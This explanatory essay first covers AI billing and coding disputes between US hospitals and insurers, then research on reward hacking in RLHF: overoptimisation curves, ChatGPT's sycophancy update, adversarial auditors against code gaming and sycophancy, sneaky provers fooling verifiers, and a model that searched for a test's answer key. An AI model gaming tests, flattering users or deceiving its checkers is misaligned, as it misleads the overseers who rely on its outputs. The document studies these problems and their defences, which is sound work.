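In one pilot, however, Optum, a health services company, worked with the Cleveland Clinic on software to automate prior authorisation, and reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own figures. They suggest that AI can remove disputes over paperwork, which is easier than settling whether a patient needs a treatment. Workshop participants also worried that AI-written justifications could raise approval rates and spending.

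Appeals give only limited evidence of how often insurers are wrong. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide largely government-funded coverage, patients or providers appeal 12% of prior authorisation denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. Out of 100 denials, that makes about 10 successful appeals, 2 unsuccessful ones and 88 denials that nobody challenged. Depending on how many of those 88 were correct, between about 10% and 98% of all denials were wrong. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 82% success rate can't be applied to the rest. Some appeals also succeed because the provider supplies a missing document, so the original denial may have been reasonable given the information available.

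### The insurers' estimate of what AI coding costs

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) is a federation of 34 insurers that together cover one in three Americans. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* estimates that about $663 million of inpatient spending may be tied to AI coding tools, and that at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending may be linked to "more aggressive coding practices". A BCBSA press release ties both amounts to AI-enabled coding and combines them into about $2.3 billion. Neither document shows how the analysts reached the totals.

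The published method comes from Wennberg and colleagues at Blue Health Intelligence, BCBSA's data partner. They examined only inpatient claims, from April 2022 to March 2025, so their paper can't support the outpatient figure. Insurers mostly pay for a hospital stay at a fixed price that depends on the type of case, and a secondary diagnosis can move the stay into a more expensive tier. The researchers compared actual spending in 2024–2025 with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. For one type of admission, the calculation amounts to

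extra spending = N × (s₁ − s₀) × (p_complex − p_ordinary)

where N is the number of stays, s₀ and s₁ are the earlier and later shares of complex stays, and the p terms are prices. With 1,000 stays, a rise from 50% to 55% and an invented price difference of $4,000, the extra spending is $200,000. The formula counts any increase in complex stays, whether it comes from AI, sicker patients or better records.

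Wennberg and colleagues looked at anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion, to argue that patients were not simply sicker. They split hospitals into those where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% and the rest.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast-growing hospitals:** anaemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
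| **Fast-growing hospitals:** transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| **Other hospitals:** anaemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| **Other hospitals:** transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the fast-growing hospitals, diagnoses tripled while transfusions rose by half. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), quoted in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), replies that doctors often treat this anaemia with iron or monitoring, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't disprove the diagnosis. The table partly supports him, since even the other hospitals had about seven diagnoses for every transfusion in 2022.

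The starting rates also favour the hospitals' explanation for at least part of the rise. The hospitals whose rates rose quickly started at half the rate of the others, which is consistent with having missed real cases. But catching up would have brought them only to about 8%, and they reached 12.3%. The rest of the increase must have another explanation, such as false diagnoses or under-recording at the other hospitals too.

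The strongest evidence is a Blue Cross insurer's audit of patients' charts. The insurer examined a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases it reviewed met established clinical criteria. But it chose an extreme example and used its own obstetrician, and the criteria are disputed. Keisha Downes, a hospital billing executive quoted in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026), points out that official guidelines let a hospital record a condition that required only evaluation or extra monitoring.

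The evidence linking more intense coding to AI is weaker than the evidence that coding has become more intense. Wennberg and colleagues infer the link from timing, surveys and vendors' press releases, without records of which tools each hospital used. BCBSA says its analysts also found hospitals that "followed the same patterns" as known AI adopters. If its totals include those hospitals, BCBSA is partly assuming the link to AI that the totals are meant to show. Earlier studies cited by Wennberg and colleagues found hospitals billing for more severe cases between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI, so AI can at most have sped up an existing trend.

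In September 2026, BCBSA published a newer estimate that an increase in complex diagnoses cost its member insurers an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into a higher-paying category. BCBSA's Luke Chalker said that several factors contribute and that AI appears to play a role. His colleague Razia Hashmi said some of the coding may be correct but thought upcoding, or billing for more than the case justifies, was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

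Insurers stand to gain if this conclusion is accepted, and hospitals stand to lose. The American Hospital Association argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and that coding rules have changed. It also notes that insurers exaggerate illness when doing so pays them. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, and a congressional advisory body reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. These insurers therefore audit hospitals while acting as agents of the government, and as agents they have the same incentive to exaggerate illness as the hospitals they audit.

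### Billing before and after AI scribes

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* measures billed visit levels at six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. For new-patient visits, the share rose by 12 to 20 points, reaching 80% at one system.

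The study has no comparison group of systems without scribes, and much of the study period came before scribes were common. The 2021 change in coding rules also fell in the middle of that period. Trilliant's earlier research found that, across physicians' offices generally, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45% between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase might have happened without scribes.

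*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, a study at the University of California San Francisco, compares doctors who adopted an AI scribe with doctors who did not. It measures billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to set payments. According to UCSF, adopters billed 5.8% more units a week and saw 2.8% more patients. These figures suggest that units per visit rose by about 3%, so roughly half the gain came from seeing more people. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed in other ways. Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that the researchers couldn't tell whether the higher billing reflected additional clinical services.

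UCSF also found no difference in the share of claims that insurers denied, and takes this as a sign that the AI-written notes met insurers' standards. They probably did, but a note written to satisfy the insurer's software would also pass, so the denial rate is as poor a guide here as the number of alarms was for expense claims.

### Accuracy or gaming

Few people in the industry seem to doubt that scribes raise billing levels. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's executive director, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all admit it in private. They disagree about what the increase means, and billing data alone can't resolve the disagreement.

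A hospital might record anaemia in 120 of every 1,000 births. It may be missing 30 of the 150 women who have the condition, in which case better software would properly add more diagnoses. Or only 50 women may have it, and the hospital records all of them along with 70 who don't, so more than half the diagnoses are false. The insurer receives 120 diagnoses in both cases.

Bot Mutiny quotes Christopher Whaley, a health economist, who says that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some conditions raise the payment without influencing the patient's care. Software is well suited to finding these conditions because a single laboratory value can be enough to support a diagnosis. Even when the value is accurate, the hospital and the insurer may disagree about whether it should count. An outside check would therefore need an agreed definition of the condition as well as an independent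 reading of the chart.

Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between unrelated health systems or their software suppliers. That is a reasonable argument against organised fraud, but gaming doesn't require a conspiracy. Vendors advertise how much extra revenue their products bring in, and one promises a five-to-one return. If hospitals buy the products with the highest returns, they will favour software that overstates illness as well as software that finds more real illness.

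As a remedy, Trilliant suggests comparing the bill with the scribe's record of the visit. This could expose a level 4 bill for a conversation that supported only level 3. It would work best with a reviewer whom neither side had chosen and with the original recording, because the scribe itself writes the note.

### What happens when the insurer cuts everyone's payment

An insurer that can't tell accurate codes from padded ones can still pay less for all of them. PHTI reports that insurers have begun to respond with across-the-board downcoding and other payment cuts, whose effects are not yet known.

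In an invented example, two clinics each have 100 visits. An insurer pays $100 for a level 3 visit and $140 for a level 4 visit. At first, both clinics bill 40 visits at level 4. Clinic A then adopts AI and bills 60 at level 4. To keep its total spending the same, the insurer cuts all fees by the same percentage.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither clinic uses AI** | $11,600 | $11,600 |
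| **A adopts AI, no cut** | $12,400 | $11,600 |
| **A adopts AI, all fees fall by 3.3%** | $11,987 | $11,213 |
| **Both adopt AI, all fees fall by 6.5%** | $11,600 | $11,600 |

Clinic B loses $387 even though it changed nothing, much as honest applicants are hurt when a lender raises its cutoff. It can recover the money by adopting AI too. Once both clinics use AI, their income is back where it started, but each now pays for software. The cut also doesn't deter padding, because it reduces payment for accurate and padded level 4 claims by the same amount.

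Clinics in B's position are often the least able to afford the loss. PHTI cites federal data suggesting that providers without these tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

Many insurers use a narrower method, paying one level lower for level 4 and 5 visits only when a doctor bills unusually many of them. The average difference is about $50, according to Advisory Board. This spares a clinic that bills like its neighbours, but a doctor with unusually sick patients can look the same as one who pads bills. The method also works less well if everyone's billing rises together, because nobody stands out. And a clinic that expects level 3 payment for a level 4 visit has a reason to document enough to bill it as level 5. The hospital association complains that insurers often make these reductions without reading the medical record.

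Lower prices may be justified even if the new codes are accurate. Insurers set their fees when doctors recorded less, so fuller records raise spending even when patients receive the same care. Workshop participants generally supported adjusting prices for this reason. PHTI suggests starting with practices whose billing levels jump suddenly. This would do less harm to clinics whose billing hasn't changed, but it would still penalise a clinic that had just begun to record its patients' illnesses properly.

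### Rules that require a human reviewer

Lawmakers have concentrated on denials. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial made on the grounds that the treatment isn't medically necessary. KFF describes similar state laws. Illinois, for example, allows only a clinician to make such a denial and forbids insurers to rely solely on an algorithm.

These rules address the danger that insurers will deny claims in bulk without considering each one. The US Department of Labor brought a case accusing a claims administrator of doing this, and the administrator settled. But a clinician who signs one suggested denial after another may stop reading them closely, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands.

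The rules also don't cover most of the billing dispute. An insurer that pays for level 3 instead of level 4 accepts that the patient needed the visit and disputes only the price, so a law about medical necessity may not apply. Most state insurance laws don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves. A rule about denials doesn't address padded claims that the insurer pays.

Some states go further and examine how well the software works. California requires insurers to assess their review tools periodically for accuracy, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect automated review systems at any time. Regulators could use these checks to learn how often the insurer's software is wrong, provided they have reliable decisions to compare it with, but they would learn nothing about the hospital's software.

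Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding. Such a law would protect clinics from unjustified payment cuts, but insurers would still have no reliable way to tell an accurate code from an inflated one.

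## Language models trained against a learned reward model

Hospitals and insurers rarely find out which diagnoses were correct, so nobody knows how much of the extra billing is gaming. Researchers who train language models can measure gaming more directly because they can design experiments in which they know the true quality of every answer. The language model is the agent, its developer is the principal, and the auditor is a reward model that scores the agent's answers during training. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

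### From comparisons to a score

People often disagree about how many marks out of ten an answer deserves, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore have a language model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person to choose one. They then train the reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to predict these choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

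P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more, and to 95% if A scores three points more. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding five points to every score wouldn't change the probabilities. Training raises the probabilities that the reward model gives to the choices people made.

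Developers then train the language model to maximise

average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the agent's answer and R(x, y) is the reward model's score. π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually one that has already learned to imitate good answers. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two have moved apart. It is the average, over the answers that the new model gives, of

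ln [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

and its unit is the nat. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3 nats. The number β is the price per nat, so at β = 0.05 that answer has to score about 0.12 more to be worth the change.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned only from comparisons of answers the old model wrote. The further the agent moves from π₀, the less useful those comparisons are for judging its answers. But the KL term measures only how far the agent has moved, so it penalizes an honest improvement and a trick equally if they change the agent by the same amount.

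### The rise and fall of true quality

Paying people to judge answers at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the truth. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the scores that both the smaller model and the gold model gave its answers.

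They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. With both methods, the small reward model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, they are

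best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. (This β has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty.) They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

Results on single prompts are less regular than the averages. One prompt in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the small reward model picked "A sponge". Out of 1,000, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold judge scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold judge scored slightly above the sponge. So the gold judge makes mistakes too, and the curves show how far an agent can exploit the gap between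 two reward models, which may be narrower than the gap between a reward model and people.

### A worked example

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.2 in the reinforcement-learning formula, and the reward model's own score rises by 0.6 for each unit of d. These values are invented, but Gao and colleagues did see a roughly straight-line rise.

| KL distance (nats) | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
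| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 7.3 | 0.00 |
| 225 | 9.0 | −0.62 |

Quality peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Here ln d is 1.5 at the peak, so d is about 4.5 and the KL distance is 20 nats. By 148 nats, quality is back to where it started, but the reward model's score has nearly tripled since the peak, so a developer who saw only the middle column would keep training.

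Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. In the example, a modest gain in robustness from a larger reward model, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15, would allow much more training before quality fell. The peak would move from 20 nats to 106, and the best quality would rise from 0.90 to 1.55.

Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, they did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a clear difference, but repeating the same ones four times had no effect.

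An agent with 6 billion parameters did not game the reward model sooner than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they considered none of their models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. They warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can do that. Their measurements don't cover models like Claude Opus 4.6, which worked out that it was taking a test and looked for the answer key.

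In these experiments, the KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run early, but it did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues say this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why quality falls

Random error in the reward model explains part of the pattern. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, the highest-scoring answers are partly good and partly lucky. Gao and colleagues show that, when both follow a normal distribution, the real share of any apparent gain is

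Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the gain is real, so noise of this kind can slow improvement but can't reverse it. The fall must have another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mainly the agent's drift towards unfamiliar answers. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the comparison data, and the reward model keeps rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

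The problem also occurs in other set-ups. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the agent directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits them, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. In video generation, *CoRe* (2026) shows a fixed reward model's score rising while image quality declines.

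Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can go with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

so the scarcer of the two sets the limit. K should therefore rise with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one invites overoptimisation. The returns to data are poor: ignoring constants, doubling a gain that data limits would mean going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

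Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons in their experiments. The slow growth is well supported, since a straight line in M fits the data badly. The square root is less certain, because a plain logarithm fits about equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiments chose among answers written in advance and did not train an agent, so the law still needs to be tested under reinforcement learning.

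### Two cases at OpenAI

Flawed rewards have also affected released products. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

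In the other case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and that the habit spread to other modes through training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the habit returned in that model. A reward that favours confident-sounding errors would be much harder to notice than one that favours goblins, and it too could be found only after the next model had started training.

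### Retraining the reward model

The obvious repair is to collect new comparisons on the agent's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated what this could achieve. If an agent covers distance d in k equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each, and if α and β stay the same and distances add up, quality increases by

β × d × ln k

Even under these favourable assumptions, each retraining in the worked example would add less at the peak than the one before. The first would add 0.62, the second 0.36 and the third 0.26.

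*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes an experiment with a 410-million-parameter agent, reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the current agent answered 1,000 prompts twice, the judge chose between the two answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new agent.

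Retraining slowed overoptimisation considerably. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round agent's true quality fell below its starting level, while agents trained from the original model with a fourth-round reward model stayed above it. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method the researchers tried.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since a pooled sample no larger than a single round did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Recency also mattered, since a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on the 1,000 from the first round.

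Gains shrink partly because the reward model comes to agree with the judge on the answers the agent usually gives, leaving fewer errors to correct. Another 1,000 comparisons are also a smaller share of a growing pool. But in every round the agent still starts giving answers unlike those in the new data, and on those answers the reward model's scores diverge from the judge's again.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the agent from the original model each round. When they continued from the latest agent instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true quality was no higher than zero in rounds three and four. At least in models this small, correcting the auditor doesn't undo what the agent has already learned from the auditor's mistakes.

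Wolf and colleagues connect this to performative prediction, in which retraining settles if people react mildly enough to the model. Here the agent reacts instead of people, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee a mild reaction, because a small change in scores can make a completely different answer the best one.

Newer methods shorten the gap between rounds. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step, using the agent's current answers, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the agent's changing internal states to the reward model. Researchers also update proof checkers alongside proof writers. *EvoRS* (2026) argues for testing reward models on the answers that training produces, as well as on a fixed set. Even frequent updates need an outside check, such as the gold judge in Wolf's experiment. Wang and colleagues cite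 a system that relied entirely on its own reward signals and often failed to develop a reliable evaluator.

### An auditor for the reward model

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and adds something to catch its mistakes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start by comparing 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits that the reward model had scored highly. The genuine answers averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89, so the score was little help in telling them apart.

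Just before it produces a score, the reward model represents each answer as 4,096 numbers. Beigi and colleagues trained a small neural network, the Auditor, to read those numbers and estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's internal numbers evidently contain information about exploits that is lost when the model reduces them to one score.

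To learn this, the auditor needs examples of exploits, and a second language model supplies them. This training opponent, the "Hacker", tries to maximise

R + λ ln A − β × KL

The first term rewards a high score from the frozen reward model. The second penalises an answer more heavily when the auditor assigns it a lower probability of being genuine. With λ at 0.5, an answer loses 0.05 points if that probability is 90% and 2.3 points if it is 1%. The KL term keeps the opponent's output recognisable as language.

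Not everything the opponent writes is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues filter its answers with

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the opponent's answer outscores the one people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the opponent's, in the space of 4,096 numbers, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the opponent's 4, G is 2. With a C of 0.9, S is 0.2, and the opponent's answer appears to have more of what people liked. With a C of 0.2, S is 1.6, and the answer becomes a training example of an exploit.

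This rule could mislabel an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind, because such an answer would also have a high score and an unusual direction. Mislabeling seems to have done little harm here. Beigi and colleagues also trained an auditor on exploits they had confirmed with each task's own measure of success. It ranked a genuine answer above an exploit 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the auditor trained on filtered examples.

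### Keeping the contest from going in circles

Two learners that adapt to each other can cycle, as the spam filter and the spammers did. They can also stall if one gets too far ahead. The opponent can't learn what might work from an auditor that catches everything, while an auditor that learns too slowly misses new exploits.

For the first 200 steps, Beigi and colleagues update the auditor once for every five updates of the opponent. After that, they update the auditor only when its average A on recent opponent answers is above 0.5, which means the opponent is fooling it. Otherwise they pause its updates so the opponent can catch up.

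They also keep a replay buffer of up to 1,000 of the opponent's past answers. An answer enters the buffer if the filter marks it as an exploit but the auditor still judges it to be genuine. When the buffer is full, new examples replace those the auditor now recognises easily. The auditor trains on a mixture of these and the opponent's current answers, so an old trick can't start to work again just because the opponent stopped using it for a while. Finally, the opponent trains against a slowly moving average of the auditor, which keeps it from adapting to each small change.

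After the full procedure, the rate of cheating on coding tasks was 18.4% with these precautions, 25.0% when the buffer was 250 instead, and 25.5% without the 200-step introduction.

### The gated reward

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues discard the opponent, freeze the auditor and train an ordinary agent on

gated reward = R × A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. Suppose a genuine answer scores 2 and an exploit scores 3. With the auditor's average verdicts and γ = 2, the genuine answer keeps 1.58 points and the exploit 0.13, so cheating no longer pays. (The formula needs positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

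The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The sycophancy rate measures how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with tests instead of solving the problem.

| | Before RLHF | RLHF, no safeguard | With KL penalty | Reward model retrained on opponent's answers | Gated reward |
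|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy** | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| **Helpfulness score** | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| **Answer length (tokens)** | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| **Code gaming** | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| **Hidden tests passed at first try** | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

With the gated reward, sycophancy fell almost to its level before RLHF, with hardly any loss of helpfulness. The KL penalty reduced sycophancy less and helpfulness much more, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping. Averaging several reward models, the remedy that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) examines, left code gaming at 40.6%. Even with the gated reward, the agent cheated on code nearly five times as often as before RLHF.

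GPT-4 decided which solutions counted as gaming, so the gaming rate depends on another AI auditor. The hidden tests are a better outside check, and there the gain over unprotected RLHF is small, at 1.3 percentage points.

Beigi and colleagues say the auditor does better than the retrained reward model because it acts throughout training, while retraining is a one-time fix that an agent can eventually get around. That isn't quite right, because the auditor is frozen during that training and so is a one-time fix too. The auditor more likely does better because it had many rounds of practice against an opponent that kept responding to it, and the retrained reward model had none.

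### Transfer between kinds of cheating

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether cheating and its detection carry over from one task to another. Training an opponent only to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detection carried over less evenly. An auditor trained on sycophancy recognised padded answers nearly as well as one trained on length, and vice versa. When auditors were trained on code gaming and tested on either of the other two, or the other way round, they ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

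The agents' behaviour followed a similar pattern. With an auditor trained on sycophancy, average answer length fell from 347 tokens to 178, while code gaming fell only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Beigi and colleagues call the effect on code weaker but meaningful. However, most of it could come from the KL penalty included in the gated training rather than from the auditor. The baseline rates in this test match those of the older Llama-2-7B, and a KL penalty alone cut that model's code gaming to 47.9%.

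This asymmetry is bad for a principal because a habit of cheating can spread to tasks where the auditor has had no training and can barely recognise it. Training one auditor on all three tasks worked nearly as well as training a separate one for each, but someone has to know in advance which kinds of cheating to include.

### Can the auditor stop learning?

Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the auditor is safe because it has already faced an opponent trying to evade it, and ordinary training puts less pressure on it. Freezing the auditor also keeps the reward steady.

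Some of their evidence supports this. The agents in the table adapted to the frozen auditor throughout the second stage and still cheated less, so the test is tougher than one with fixed attacks. In another experiment, the researchers trained the opponent on the gated reward itself, and its yield of confirmed exploits dropped from 0.71 to 0.44. The gated reward therefore seems to give a model a weaker push towards cheating than the opponent's own objective does.

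The agent can still gain reward by fooling the auditor. An exploit that raises A from 0.21 to 0.89 multiplies its reward by 18 when γ is 2. The agent is also less constrained than the opponent was, because its KL penalty is 0.05 instead of 0.1. If training ran to completion, a lead of 0.2 in reward would multiply an answer's odds against a rival answer by about 7 under the opponent's penalty and about 55 under the agent's. With a long enough run, the agent could therefore produce answers that the opponent never produced and the auditor never saw. Lowering the opponent's penalty to match isn't an easy fix, because code gaming ended at 22.8% instead of 18.4% when the first stage used a penalty of 0.05.

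The experiments covered three tasks and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with about 72 hours of training on eight graphics processors. None compared a frozen auditor with one that kept learning. True performance held up until the runs ended. A robust auditor would produce this result, but an overoptimisation curve also looks like this before its peak. In the worked example, a test that ended at 20 nats would have shown only improvement.

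The auditor learns what is genuine from answers that people preferred, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may also miss faults in the preference data itself. More training wouldn't fix this. They checked the preferred answers against each task's own measure of success, but many chatbot requests have no such measure. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, as they may have done before ChatGPT's April 2025 update, the auditor can be trained to treat flattery as genuine.

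To test freezing directly, researchers could run the second stage several times longer, with a frozen auditor and with one that keeps learning, and compare the two resulting agents on hidden tests. They could also train a new opponent against the finished auditor to see how quickly it finds exploits that the first opponent missed. Until someone runs these tests, a developer who freezes the auditor would be wise to keep checking a sample of the agent's answers by other means, and to resume the auditor's training if its verdicts begin to disagree with those checks.

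## Proof writers and proof checkers trained together

The most favourable evidence for training an agent and its auditor together comes from mathematics. The agent writes a solution or a proof, a verifier scores it, and each then trains on what the other produced. Retraining reward models in this way slowed overoptimisation but didn't end it. In the best of the mathematical experiments, people outside the training loop judged that the agent's work had improved, and the verifier became harder to fool. It helps that mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, whereas hospitals and insurers rarely agree on a diagnosis.

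### A prover that always argues for yes

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out the basic design in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question and earns reward for being right. A more powerful model, the prover, sends it a message and earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the true answer is no. Both gain from a good proof when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

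The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can learn to use any information in its messages, including signs that the answer is no, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier first commits to a rule for cases it hasn't yet seen, the prover can gain only by sending messages the rule accepts. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound ones, provided the verifier can learn such a rule. The bank that set its cutoff with the applicants' response in mind also moved first in this sense.

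In one test, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a small image but could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised its messages directly. The verifier still rejected all false claims in the first case and about 99% in the second. A verifier trained with a prover that only ever helped accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables call these figures precision and its captions call them specificity. Only specificity, the share of false claims rejected, fits a verifier that also accepted every true claim.)

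### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the idea on language models solving grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get final answers right. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

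The researchers then added a verifier whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The prover is a single model, and the prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. A simple program checks correctness against an answer key, and neither model can influence that check.

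Each round starts by training a fresh verifier on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh prover then trains against this verifier until the sneaky solutions score as well as the helpful ones, and those sneaky solutions go into the next verifier's training data. The older solutions serve the same purpose as Beigi and colleagues' replay buffer.

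In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round has correct arithmetic but multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, giving 75.

The sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers purely to deceive. Within 8,000 training steps, none of these could fool a verifier that was past the first round and had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to some of these attacks until round four.

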